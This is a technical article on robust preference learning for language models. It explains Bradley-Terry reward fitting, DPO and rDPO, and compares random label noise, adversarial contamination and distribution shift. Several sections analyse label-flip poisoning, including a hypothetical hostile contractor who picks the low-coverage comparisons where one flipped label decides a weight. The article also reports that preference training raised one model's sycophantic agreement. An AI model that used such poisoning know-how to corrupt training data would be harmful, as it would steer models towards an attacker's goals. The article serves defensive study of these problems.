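# Random label noise, adversarial corruption and distribution shift in preference learning: three robustness targets and the methods built for each

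## How are models trained on comparisons, and what can go wrong with the data?

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons. A person or a second model marks the better of two outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. The approach suits tasks where people recognise good work more easily than they can define it, such as summarising an article or answering a complaint tactfully. Its use in language models became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and it is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning, where the model imitates good answers; preference tuning, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable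 answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning depends on the quality of its comparisons, and a sizeable literature on "robust" preference learning deals with comparisons that are wrong or are correct only for a different group of people.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for which response was preferred. The label is relative, so both responses may be correct or both may be wrong. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such a pair.

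A human annotator reads a conversation and chooses between two candidate replies. Many interfaces ask for more than a choice. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. The developers reduced these answers to binary labels before training, so narrow and easy wins look the same in the data. Companies usually buy this labour from vendors. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, a smaller one costs around $500,000, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

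Models now do much of the judging. For UltraFeedback, the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, a language model scored several responses to each prompt, and the dataset's users paired the best-scoring response with a randomly chosen worse one. Some developers also label pairs without judging them. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, rely on the principle that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either, which *Olmo 3* (2025) calls delta learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs, the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller, so the label depends only on which model wrote each response. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000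 more cover conversations of several turns. The same paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after training on preference pairs, and that delta-learning pairs alone led to a higher rate than judged pairs alone. Training on preference pairs can therefore teach a model an unwanted habit even when the labels are correct by the rule that produced them.

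### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from labels one needs some account of where they come from. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward r and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function.

In this model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, a lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 wins about 95%. Even a perfectly attentive annotator will therefore sometimes prefer the response with the lower reward, about 27 times in 100 when the lead is 1. A label favouring the worse response is not proof of an error. Errors and attacks add to the randomness that the model already assumes.

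Fitting a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

In practice the reward model is a large language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Theorists usually assume a simpler, linear reward, r = ⟨θ, φ⟩, where φ is a known list of d features of the prompt and response and θ holds the unknown weights. If v = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference in features, then A wins with probability σ(⟨θ, v⟩). This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with v as the input and the label as the outcome. For example, the features might be politeness and length, with weights 1 and −0.25. If A is one unit more polite and two units longer than B, its reward is higher by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and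 it wins about 62% of the time.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that, with clean data, the error in this regression's estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of pairs, provided the error is measured along the directions in which the pairs differ. For a language model, φ would be the output of the network with its last layer removed. The theory, like most theorems in this field, assumes that φ is fixed, whereas real training usually changes it too.

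### Two training routes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the fitted reward in a second step. The language model, in this role called the policy π, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. β sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

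Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. With y_w for the response labelled as the winner and y_l for the loser, what remains is the margin

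z = β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))],

and DPO minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−z)) over the dataset. This is the reward model's loss again, except that the policy itself now supplies the reward. Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. A positive margin means that the policy has since moved towards the labelled winner.

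In the gradient of the loss, each pair has a weight of σ(−z). The weight is about 0.05 at z = 3, where the policy firmly agrees with the label, and about 0.95 at z = −3, where it firmly disagrees. Rafailov and colleagues present this weighting as a strength, and their experiments suggest that a simpler loss without it can make the model degenerate. The weighting helps when the labels are correct, because training concentrates on the pairs that the policy gets wrong. However, reversing a label reverses the sign of z, so a pair that the policy got right at z = 3 moves to z = −3 and receives about twenty times the weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) notes that DPO treats every reported comparison as correct.

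The same theoretical analysis can cover both routes. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that DPO also reduces to logistic regression on feature differences if the policy is log-linear, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to e^⟨θ, φ⟩. An error bound for the regression therefore gives a guarantee for either method.

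### Suboptimality and coverage

Such guarantees usually concern the suboptimality gap, which is the expected true reward of some comparison policy minus that of the learned policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, worth 1 and 0.4. The comparison policy always gives the better reply. The learned policy gives it 70% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.82 and its gap is 0.18. An error in the reward model doesn't affect the gap if the policy still picks the same replies, but even a small error can widen the gap considerably if it changes which reply the policy picks.

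Whether a small gap is achievable depends on coverage, that is, on how well the data represent the directions in feature space that matter for the policy one wants to judge. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

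The dataset compares a₁ with a₂ on n − 1 occasions and a₂ with a₃ once. Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, that feature's weight can be estimated precisely, but only one label carries information about the first feature's weight. In that comparison a₃ is the better response, but under Bradley-Terry a₂ still wins about 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward will choose a₁ or a₂ and lose at least 1 compared with a₄. Averaged over the possible labels, the loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, even though no label has been corrupted.

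Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism, which judges each policy by the lowest reward that remains plausible given the data. The apparent merit of a₁ and a₂ mostly disappears because it rests on a single label. The advantage of a₄ over a₃ rests on the second feature, which the data cover thoroughly, and the gap now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the guarantee for pessimistic RLHF requires data that cover only the one policy used for comparison. Standard DPO does not account for its uncertainty, and its bound requires coverage of every policy in the class, which is often much harder to satisfy.

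### One project, three kinds of trouble

Suppose a company orders 100,000 preference pairs for a customer service assistant, and tired annotators click the wrong reply 5% of the time, whatever the question. About 5,000 labels will then be reversed. Because these errors are spread roughly evenly, correct labels will far outnumber them in almost any type of comparison with many pairs.

Next, a hostile contractor gets hold of the finished file. He reverses only 500 labels, but he reads everything first and chooses which ones. He would do better to skip comparisons that the data repeat thousands of times and look for cases like a₂ against a₃, where one label determines a whole weight. In that example the honest label favours a₃ about 73% of the time, and reversing it produces the same bad policy that chance produces in the other 27%. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference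 Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider this sort of attack plausible because the attacker does not need to add large numbers of new pairs, and they note that the flips can steer training towards a policy the attacker chooses.

Suppose the company catches the contractor, restores the file and corrects the careless clicks, then launches the assistant in another country. The annotators liked long, warm replies, but customers in the new market want short, blunt ones. The assistant disappoints them even though every label accurately records what an annotator preferred. Lambert lists it as an open question whether preferences collected from paid professionals transfer to the people who eventually use the model. He also asks whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal. In this example, a few annotators may have shared the new customers'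 taste, so treating their disagreement as noise could discard useful information.

The literature uses "robust" for protection against random label noise, adversarial corruption and distribution shift alike. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) apply distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst distribution within some distance of its training data, to noisy training pairs. They swapped labels at random to show how such noise harms DPO. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) name malicious manipulation and ordinary human inconsistency as separate sources of bad data, but treat both as a fraction of altered examples. A table of "robust DPO variants" by Luo and colleagues includes a method that corrects for a known rate of flips, another that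 optimises for worst-case distributions, and several that judge pairs one at a time. Yang and colleagues distinguish the problems more carefully. They say that earlier robust versions of RLHF and DPO mainly address random noise or shifting preferences, and that strategically chosen flips need a different analysis.

The distinction matters in practice for the company. A method with a proven guarantee against careless clicks might fail against the contractor, and a method that limits the contractor's influence by ignoring surprising labels might also ignore the few annotators who would have liked the short replies. The question throughout is what a guarantee against one of these problems implies about the other two.

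## What does each threat model allow, and when does it strike?

In the customer service example, the careless clicks and the contractor's edits were already in the file when training began, while the new customers turned up after the assistant was finished. A threat model spells out such differences: who or what picks the errors, what they can look at first, how many errors there can be, and how much of this the learner knows. ("The learner" here means whoever trains the model.)

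### Before and after training

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, lay out a cycle that begins with a clean distribution P₀, which describes the data one would like to have. Contamination may turn P₀ into a different distribution, P_train. The learner receives a finite sample, fits a model to it, and releases the model into an environment P_test. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use almost the same scheme, which comes to

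P₀ → contamination → P_train → sampling → training → shift → P_test.

A model can do badly at the end of this chain because the sample was too small (overfitting), because P_train differs from P₀ (contamination), or because P_test differs from P₀ (shift). Blanchet and colleagues treat the choice of the model's parameters as the decision, so they call contamination a pre-decision error and overfitting and shift post-decision errors.

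With contamination alone, P_test equals P₀, so the right answer is fixed before training starts, and the learner's task is to recover P₀ from a damaged sample. With shift alone, P_train equals P₀, so the training data are accurate, but they come from a population that the model will not serve. The learner's task is then to do well on some unknown neighbour of P₀.

Timing also decides who moves first. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes both data contamination and distribution shift as games. Someone who poisons the data must act before the learner has chosen a model, without knowing which model it will be. Someone who attacks a deployed model has full access to it and can search for inputs on which it fails. The learner therefore moves last under contamination and has some hope of undoing the damage, but has to commit first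 under shift, which is why the two literatures use such different training rules.

The terminology does little to distinguish the threat models. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the statistician Peter Huber with coining the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers in the data. Distributionally robust optimisation now mostly means protection against distribution shift.

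### Random flips

With random label noise nobody chooses the errors. In the model that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adopt, an annotator forms a true preference between two responses, and chance then reverses the recorded label with probability ε, whatever the prompt or the responses. If A beats B with probability p in clean labels, it wins the noisy ones with probability

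q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

The rate has to be below 1/2. At 1/2, q is 1/2 for every p and the labels carry no information. At lower rates, q stays on the same side of 1/2 as p, so noise shrinks the better response's apparent lead but never reverses it.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows the flip rate, ε. In practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. The learner does know the rate in the setting Zhou and colleagues study, where organisations flip labels on purpose so that no single record reveals what a person prefers. This technique, called randomised response, comes from survey research, and whoever runs it sets the flip rate.

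Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, allow two flip rates, ε_p for pairs whose first response is truly better and ε_n for pairs whose second response is. The distinction matters when the order of responses is informative, for example if a file always lists GPT-4's response first and an annotator favours GPT-4 regardless of quality. Nishimori and colleagues show that randomly swapping the order within pairs merges the two rates into one, πε_p + (1 − π)ε_n, where π is the share of pairs whose first response is better before swapping. In their example, π = 0.8, ε_p = 0 and ε_n = 0.5 give a single rate of 0.1.

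That average is only partly reassuring, because the flip rate still depends on the responses themselves, even though it no longer depends on position. In the GPT-4 case, every error falls on a pair where the other model wrote the better response, and shuffling doesn't change this.

Noise of this kind is instance-dependent. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) replace ε in the formula above with a separate flip probability ε_x for each pair x. In their model, an annotator first forms a true preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and then an outside disturbance, such as distraction, may reverse it. Their estimate of ε_x depends on the length of the responses, the probability the language model assigns to the text, and the gap between the model's ratings of the two responses. The learner has to estimate these flip probabilities from the same noisy labels.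 Some may exceed 1/2, in which case most labels on that kind of comparison are wrong. Xu and colleagues also list malicious alteration among the causes of flips, but their model describes an attacker only to the extent that his choices correlate with those features, so it would not fit well a contractor who looks for the single label that decides a weight.

### Contamination by an adversary

In Huber's model, from 1964, the learner's data come from a mixture,

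P_train = (1 − α)P₀ + αH,

where H can be any distribution. The adversary picks H before anyone draws the sample. He can therefore plan around the clean population, but not around the accidents of a particular dataset. In Huber's original version the learner knows α. Blanchet and colleagues point out that this adversary can add data but cannot subtract any. He can pour in fake comparisons in which curt replies win, but he has no means of picking out the honest comparisons in which they lose. A somewhat stronger adversary may choose any P_train within a set total variation distance of P₀. (Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) That adversary can take probability away as well as add it.

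Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use a mixture in which H contains only pairs whose winner and loser have been swapped. They keep prompts and responses clean, citing a proof by Wu and colleagues that ordinary DPO is already robust to noisy responses. Their learner has no clean validation data and is not told what fraction of the pairs is contaminated, so they assume instead that a model close to the truth would give flipped pairs almost no probability. This assumption is more plausible when one response is clearly better than when the two are close, because even clean labels on close pairs often favour the worse response.

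Under strong contamination, as Li and colleagues define it, the adversary inspects all N clean samples and then replaces up to a fraction α of them with anything he likes. Contamination therefore comes after sampling, which reverses their order in the chain above. Because he sees the samples first, the adversary can tell, for instance, when a single label determines the weight on some feature. Huber's adversary acts before sampling, so he cannot know this.

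Papers on preference learning differ in what this adversary can change. Zhou and colleagues let him change only labels, setting up to αn of them to any values he chooses. Yang and colleagues also restrict him to labels and give him a budget of K flips. Their learner sees the attacked file and knows an upper bound on K, but has no clean validation data and doesn't know which pairs were flipped. They use an unusual standard of success, comparing the defended model with what ordinary DPO would have learned from the file before the attack, whereas Zhou and colleagues measure the suboptimality gap. If the original file covered some important feature badly, a defence that was perfect by Yang and colleagues' standard would reproduce the mistakes ordinary DPO would have made as a result.

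Mandal and colleagues give the attacker the most freedom, since he can change the features of the two options as well as the label. He inspects the finished dataset and then modifies up to some fraction of its records, which is strong contamination under the usual definitions, although they call it a "Huber contamination model of human preferences". A method with a proof only for Huber's mixture may fail against an attacker who has seen the dataset.

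An attacker who can also change the features is considerably more powerful than one who can only flip labels. In the earlier example with four responses, an attacker limited to labels can reverse the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. One who can rewrite whole records could also turn a few hundred of the redundant comparisons of a₁ with a₂ into comparisons of a₂ with a₃, all won by a₂. In a linear model, a flip reverses the feature difference v of an existing pair but doesn't change its length, so the existing pairs limit what each flip can achieve. An attacker who rewrites features is limited only by whatever general bound the theory places on them, which is much looser.

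An adversary can also corrupt labels while the data are still being collected. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an agent acts, receives a label, and acts again. The adversary sees each clean label before deciding whether to flip it, but cannot see the full dataset in advance. It can flip at most C labels in total, a limit the learner knows. Each trajectory, or recorded run of behaviour, gets only one label, so the learner cannot ask for repeated labels and take the majority.

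When labels undergo both random flips and adversarial corruption, the order matters. Suppose an organisation randomly flips 20% of labels for privacy, and an adversary can move the share of labels favouring A by 10 percentage points. If the adversary acts before the privacy step, the random flips shrink that shift to 6 points. The standard correction for known noise divides by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, so here it divides by 0.6 and restores the shift to 10 points. If the adversary acts after the privacy step, the shift is still 10 points when the correction is applied, and the correction inflates it to nearly 17. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for linear models, corruption after the privacy step is the harder case.

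### Shift after training

A preference record has several parts, and any of them can change between training and use. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the distribution for each group of annotators as

P(prompt) · P(response pair | prompt) · P(label | prompt, response pair),

and add the proportions in which the groups occur. For the company, a shift in prompts might mean that customers abroad ask more about refunds. A shift in response pairs would mean that the trained assistant writes replies unlike any in the file. People's judgement of the same two replies could change, or a taste that was rare among the annotators could turn out to be common among customers.

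In distributionally robust optimisation, the ambiguity set usually consists of the distributions within a chosen radius ρ of the training distribution, and the learner minimises the worst expected loss over that set. The worst case is what an opponent would choose if they studied the trained policy and then picked the least favourable population allowed, though there need not be a real opponent. The learner must choose ρ but cannot tell from clean data how large it should be, because the shift has not happened yet.

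There is little agreement on which parts of the data distribution should be allowed to shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the prompts shift and measures the change by total variation, so a radius of 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to move to other prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only against shifts in the label given the prompt and responses. It argues that more data will settle the uncertainty about prompts and responses, while human judgement stays subjective and can vary in the same person from one day to the next. This argument is persuasive for sampling error but weaker for deployment, because a million prompts from one country may be a poor guide to what people ask in another.

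*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in the preference distribution as a whole. It argues that an earlier method, which trains for the worst-case weighting of several annotator groups, does not address distribution shift. But Jian and Yang count a changed mix of groups as distribution shift. Their usage seems better, because the company encountered a different mix of tastes abroad.

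Jian and Yang allow groups, prompts and labels to shift, each within its own radius, but hold the response pairs constant because an offline dataset fixes them. A deployed model, however, writes its own responses, and training is meant to change them. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that the pairs come from the instruction-tuned model, not from the policy one is trying to estimate. Some shift in responses therefore occurs in practically every project, even if people's preferences stay the same.

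Jian and Yang also compare robust variants of DPO by the kind of shift each one handles. They list rDPO (Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for a known flip rate) and Dr. DPO (which gives less weight to pairs with high loss) under shift in the label given the pair. The grouping makes sense because a flipped label and a changed taste both alter how often A beats B. But random flips corrupt the training labels, so the goal is to recover the clean distribution, whereas under a real shift the training labels are already clean. The classification doesn't distinguish differences that arise before training from those that arise after it.

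### What 68% of the labels can tell

Suppose response A beats response B in 68% of labels, there are enough labels to ignore sampling error, and whatever goes wrong affects at most 20% of the labels on this comparison.

| What may have happened | A's win rate | Is A the winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a known rate of 20% | 0.80 | Yes |
| Random flips at an unknown rate up to 20% | 0.68 to 0.80 | Yes |
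| Huber mixture with up to 20% contamination | 0.60 to 0.85 | Yes |
| An adversary inspected the labels and changed up to 20% | 0.48 to 0.88 | Unknown |
| Clean labels, then a shift of up to 20 points | 0.68 now, 0.48 to 0.88 later | Yes now, unknown later |

For known random flips, solving the formula for p gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.80. In the Huber case, suppose 20 of 100 labels come from another source. The other 80 are a clean sample, and between 48 and 68 of them favour A, so the clean rate lies between 48/80 = 0.60 and 68/80 = 0.85. An adversary who inspects the labels can do more damage because he chooses which 20 to overwrite. He may have changed 20 clean labels from B to A, in which case A originally had 48 of 100 and B was ahead.

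More labels help only with random flips. The standard error of the corrected estimate falls from about 8 percentage points with 100 labels to below 1 with 10,000. The adversary's budget grows with the dataset, so the interval under adversarial corruption does not narrow.

The last two rows of the table contain the same interval, but for different reasons. After an attack, the current true rate is unknown, and a fresh, honest round of annotation would reveal it. Before a shift, the learner already has the right rate for today's population, so relabelling the old pairs with the same annotators would return 0.68 again. The uncertainty is about people who have not yet given an opinion.

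Assuming that the 20% applies to this one comparison restricts the adversary more than most threat models do, because they set a budget for the whole dataset. With 1,000 comparisons of 100 labels each, an adversary who may change 20% of all labels can change 20,000, enough to overwrite 200 comparisons completely. If this comparison is one of them, we can learn nothing from the 68%. Random flips cannot be targeted at particular comparisons in this way.

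Under instance-dependent noise, if the flip probability for this pair is unknown, the 68% fits both a true rate of 0.95 with 30% flips and a true rate of 0.20 with 80% flips. More labels on this pair cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the learner needs assumptions about how rewards and flip rates vary across pairs.

Another explanation involves no errors. Suppose 80% of the annotators choose A 80% of the time, and the other 20% have the opposite taste and choose it 20% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the labels. A true rate of 0.80 with 20% random flips gives the same sum, so the overall share cannot distinguish random flips from differences in taste. If the annotators who usually reject A represent 80% of the customers in the new market, A will win only 32% of the time there, well outside the 20-point margin in the table.

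## What do random label flips at a constant rate do, and how are they corrected?

Random flips at a constant rate ε turn a true win rate of p into q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε, which shrinks the better response's lead without reversing it. A fitted reward depends on the size of that lead, so the flips distort the reward.

### The effect on a fitted reward

The logistic loss fits the win rates in the noisy labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that, with unlimited noisy data, DPO learns the noisy win rate q instead of the true win rate p. The error is 2ε|p − 1/2|, which is largest for the clearest pairs. If ε = 0.2, a true reward gap of 1 means a win rate of 73%, which the flips lower to 64%. Under Bradley-Terry, 64% corresponds to a gap of only 0.57. A gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22. No gap can appear larger than 1.39, because even a response that should always lose wins 20% of its labels.

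The flips therefore compress large gaps more than small ones, and the noisy win rates no longer follow a Bradley-Terry model. This can change a ranking. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the data compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. The noisy labels put A 1.36 above D. They put B 0.99 above C and C 0.99 above D, so B ends up 1.97 above D and ranks higher than A. More labels on the same three comparisons would not correct this error. A direct comparison of A with B would still favour A, but a preference dataset contains very few of the possible comparisons, and the reward model has to infer the rest.

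### Correcting the loss

If the learner knows ε, it can look for a new loss L whose average over the random flips equals the clean loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). A label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and a flip reverses the sign of the margin, so the condition is

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z) = ℓ(z).

It must also hold for −z, which gives (1 − ε)L(−z) + εL(z) = ℓ(−z). Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The L(−z) terms cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is

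L(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. It is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed policy, its expected value on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. Natarajan, one of Chowdhury's two co-authors, had published the same correction for ordinary classification with other collaborators in 2013.

A simpler form shows better what the correction does. Because log(1 + e^z) = z + log(1 + e^(−z)), we have ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and substituting this gives

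L(z) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

So the rDPO loss is the DPO loss plus a term linear in the margin z. In DPO, the gradient moves the policy towards the response labelled as the winner with weight σ(−z), which shrinks as the margin grows. In rDPO the weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.75 at ε = 0.3, however well the policy already fits the label.

This method strengthens the pull of every label, including the flipped ones, rather than weakening suspicious labels. It works because labels on opposite sides pull against each other. In the earlier example, 68 of 100 labels favoured A and ε was 0.2, so each label gets an extra pull of 1/3. The 68 labels each pull towards A with strength σ(−z) + 1/3, and the other 32 each pull away from A with strength σ(z) + 1/3. The two sides balance at σ(z) = 0.80, the true win rate.

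The argument assumes that labels can conflict, either on the same pair or on pairs with similar features. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can lower the rDPO loss indefinitely by raising every margin, because −εz/(1 − 2ε) has no lower bound. DPO also favours ever larger margins on such data, but its gradient shrinks as they grow and its loss cannot fall below zero. The theory rules this problem out by assuming a bound on the policy's weights, while practitioners have to rely on short training. The argument also assumes that the flips are random. The constant gradient of rDPO at large margins is just as strong on labels that an attacker has chosen, which is the case Yang and colleagues study.

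Another drawback is variance. At a given margin z, the flips give L a variance of ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)². With z = 3, its standard deviation rises from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to 7.3 at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues note that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and leaves the best policy unchanged. But it also shrinks the differences in expected loss between policies by the same factor as the standard deviation, so the policies are no easier to tell apart.

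### Two other uses of a known rate

The learner could instead build the noise into the model and maximise the probability of the recorded labels, which means minimising −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]. This is a biased estimate of the clean loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but the bias does little harm because, with enough data, the loss is smallest when the predicted noisy win rate equals q, which happens exactly when σ(z) = p. The loss also never exceeds −log ε, so a single label that strongly disagrees with the model's prediction has limited influence. However, the loss isn't convex, which makes the best fit harder to find. Luo and colleagues build their method on this likelihood, replacing the common rate with a separate reliability for each pair.

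Label smoothing looks almost the same as rDPO but does something quite different. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimises

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz.

The linear term that cDPO adds to the loss slopes the other way, so a label's pull is σ(−z) − ε. Once the policy gives the labelled winner a win probability above 1 − ε, training lowers that probability. This guards against overconfidence but doesn't undo the noise. If 68% of labels favour A and ε = 0.2, cDPO settles on 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 61%, which is further from the true 80% than plain DPO's 68%. Plain DPO would also reach 61% if the labels were flipped a second time at the same rate.

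### What Chowdhury and colleagues proved and measured

For log-linear policies, they prove that the error in rDPO's estimated weights is of order

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

that is, 1/(1 − 2ε) times the rate for clean data with d features and n pairs. As before, this is the error along the directions in which the pairs differ. If the instruction-tuned model that wrote the responses covers all the features, the suboptimality gap shrinks at the same rate, multiplied by a factor for the quality of that coverage. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as with clean labels.

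| Flip rate ε | Minimum pull per label | Error grows by | Data needed grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |

The bound has a hidden constant that grows exponentially with the largest margin the policy class allows. For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that does not shrink with more data, so it is of little use for predicting how a real language model will behave.

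Their experiments date from early 2024 and mostly use GPT-2 large, which was already old and small. In the first, the model continued the opening 20 tokens of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept 12,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped labels with probability 0.4. DPO on clean labels reached an average reward of 0.99. On noisy labels, DPO fell to 0.72 after 400 steps and ended at 0.88 after 1,000, while cDPO ended at 0.83 and rDPO stayed at 0.99 at every checkpoint. They also applied the corrections to a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning, which scored 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

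This setting suits rDPO well, because the flips follow its assumption exactly and pairs of responses close in quality have been removed. The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, whose noise rate is unknown. Of the four values of ε tested, 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose over the starting model's by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO.

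### The cost of a wrong rate

Suppose the learner enters a guess g in place of the true ε. With enough data, rDPO then fits a win rate of (q − g)/(1 − 2g). For the pair with 68% of labels for A and a true rate of 0.2, the results are:

| Guess g | Fitted win rate | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
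| 0.32 or more | none below 1 | no limit |

Guessing the flip rate ten points too low shrinks the gap by 30%, while guessing ten points too high more than doubles it. Once the guess reaches the share of labels that favour B, the margin has no finite optimum, and pairs with a clearer winner reach that point at even lower guesses. Guessing low is therefore safer. Liang and colleagues criticise rDPO as noise-tolerant only when ε exactly equals the true noise proportion. They are right about recovering the reward, but if a pair has enough labels of its own, no guess below 1/2 reverses its fitted order.

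Tuning ε on held-out data doesn't fully solve the problem. Uniform flips in the held-out labels lower every policy's measured accuracy predictably without changing the ranking of policies, so the test is still useful. But accuracy depends only on which response a policy puts first, so it doesn't show whether the gaps are the right size. The value that Chowdhury and colleagues chose for the Anthropic data may be an example. They found that 0.1 worked best, although Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite concerns that noise affects more than a quarter of that dataset's labels.

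### Losses that need no rate

Some losses make knowledge of ε unnecessary. Call a loss symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every z. Its average over random flips is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

If a loss's values at z and −z add up to a constant, noise only multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the policy that minimises the clean expected loss also minimises the noisy one, whatever ε is. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) credits papers by Ghosh and colleagues from 2015 and 2017 with introducing the idea. Losses with this property include the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z), the "unhinged" loss 1 − z, and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The logistic loss does not qualify, because its values at z and −z add up to a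 larger sum as z moves away from zero.

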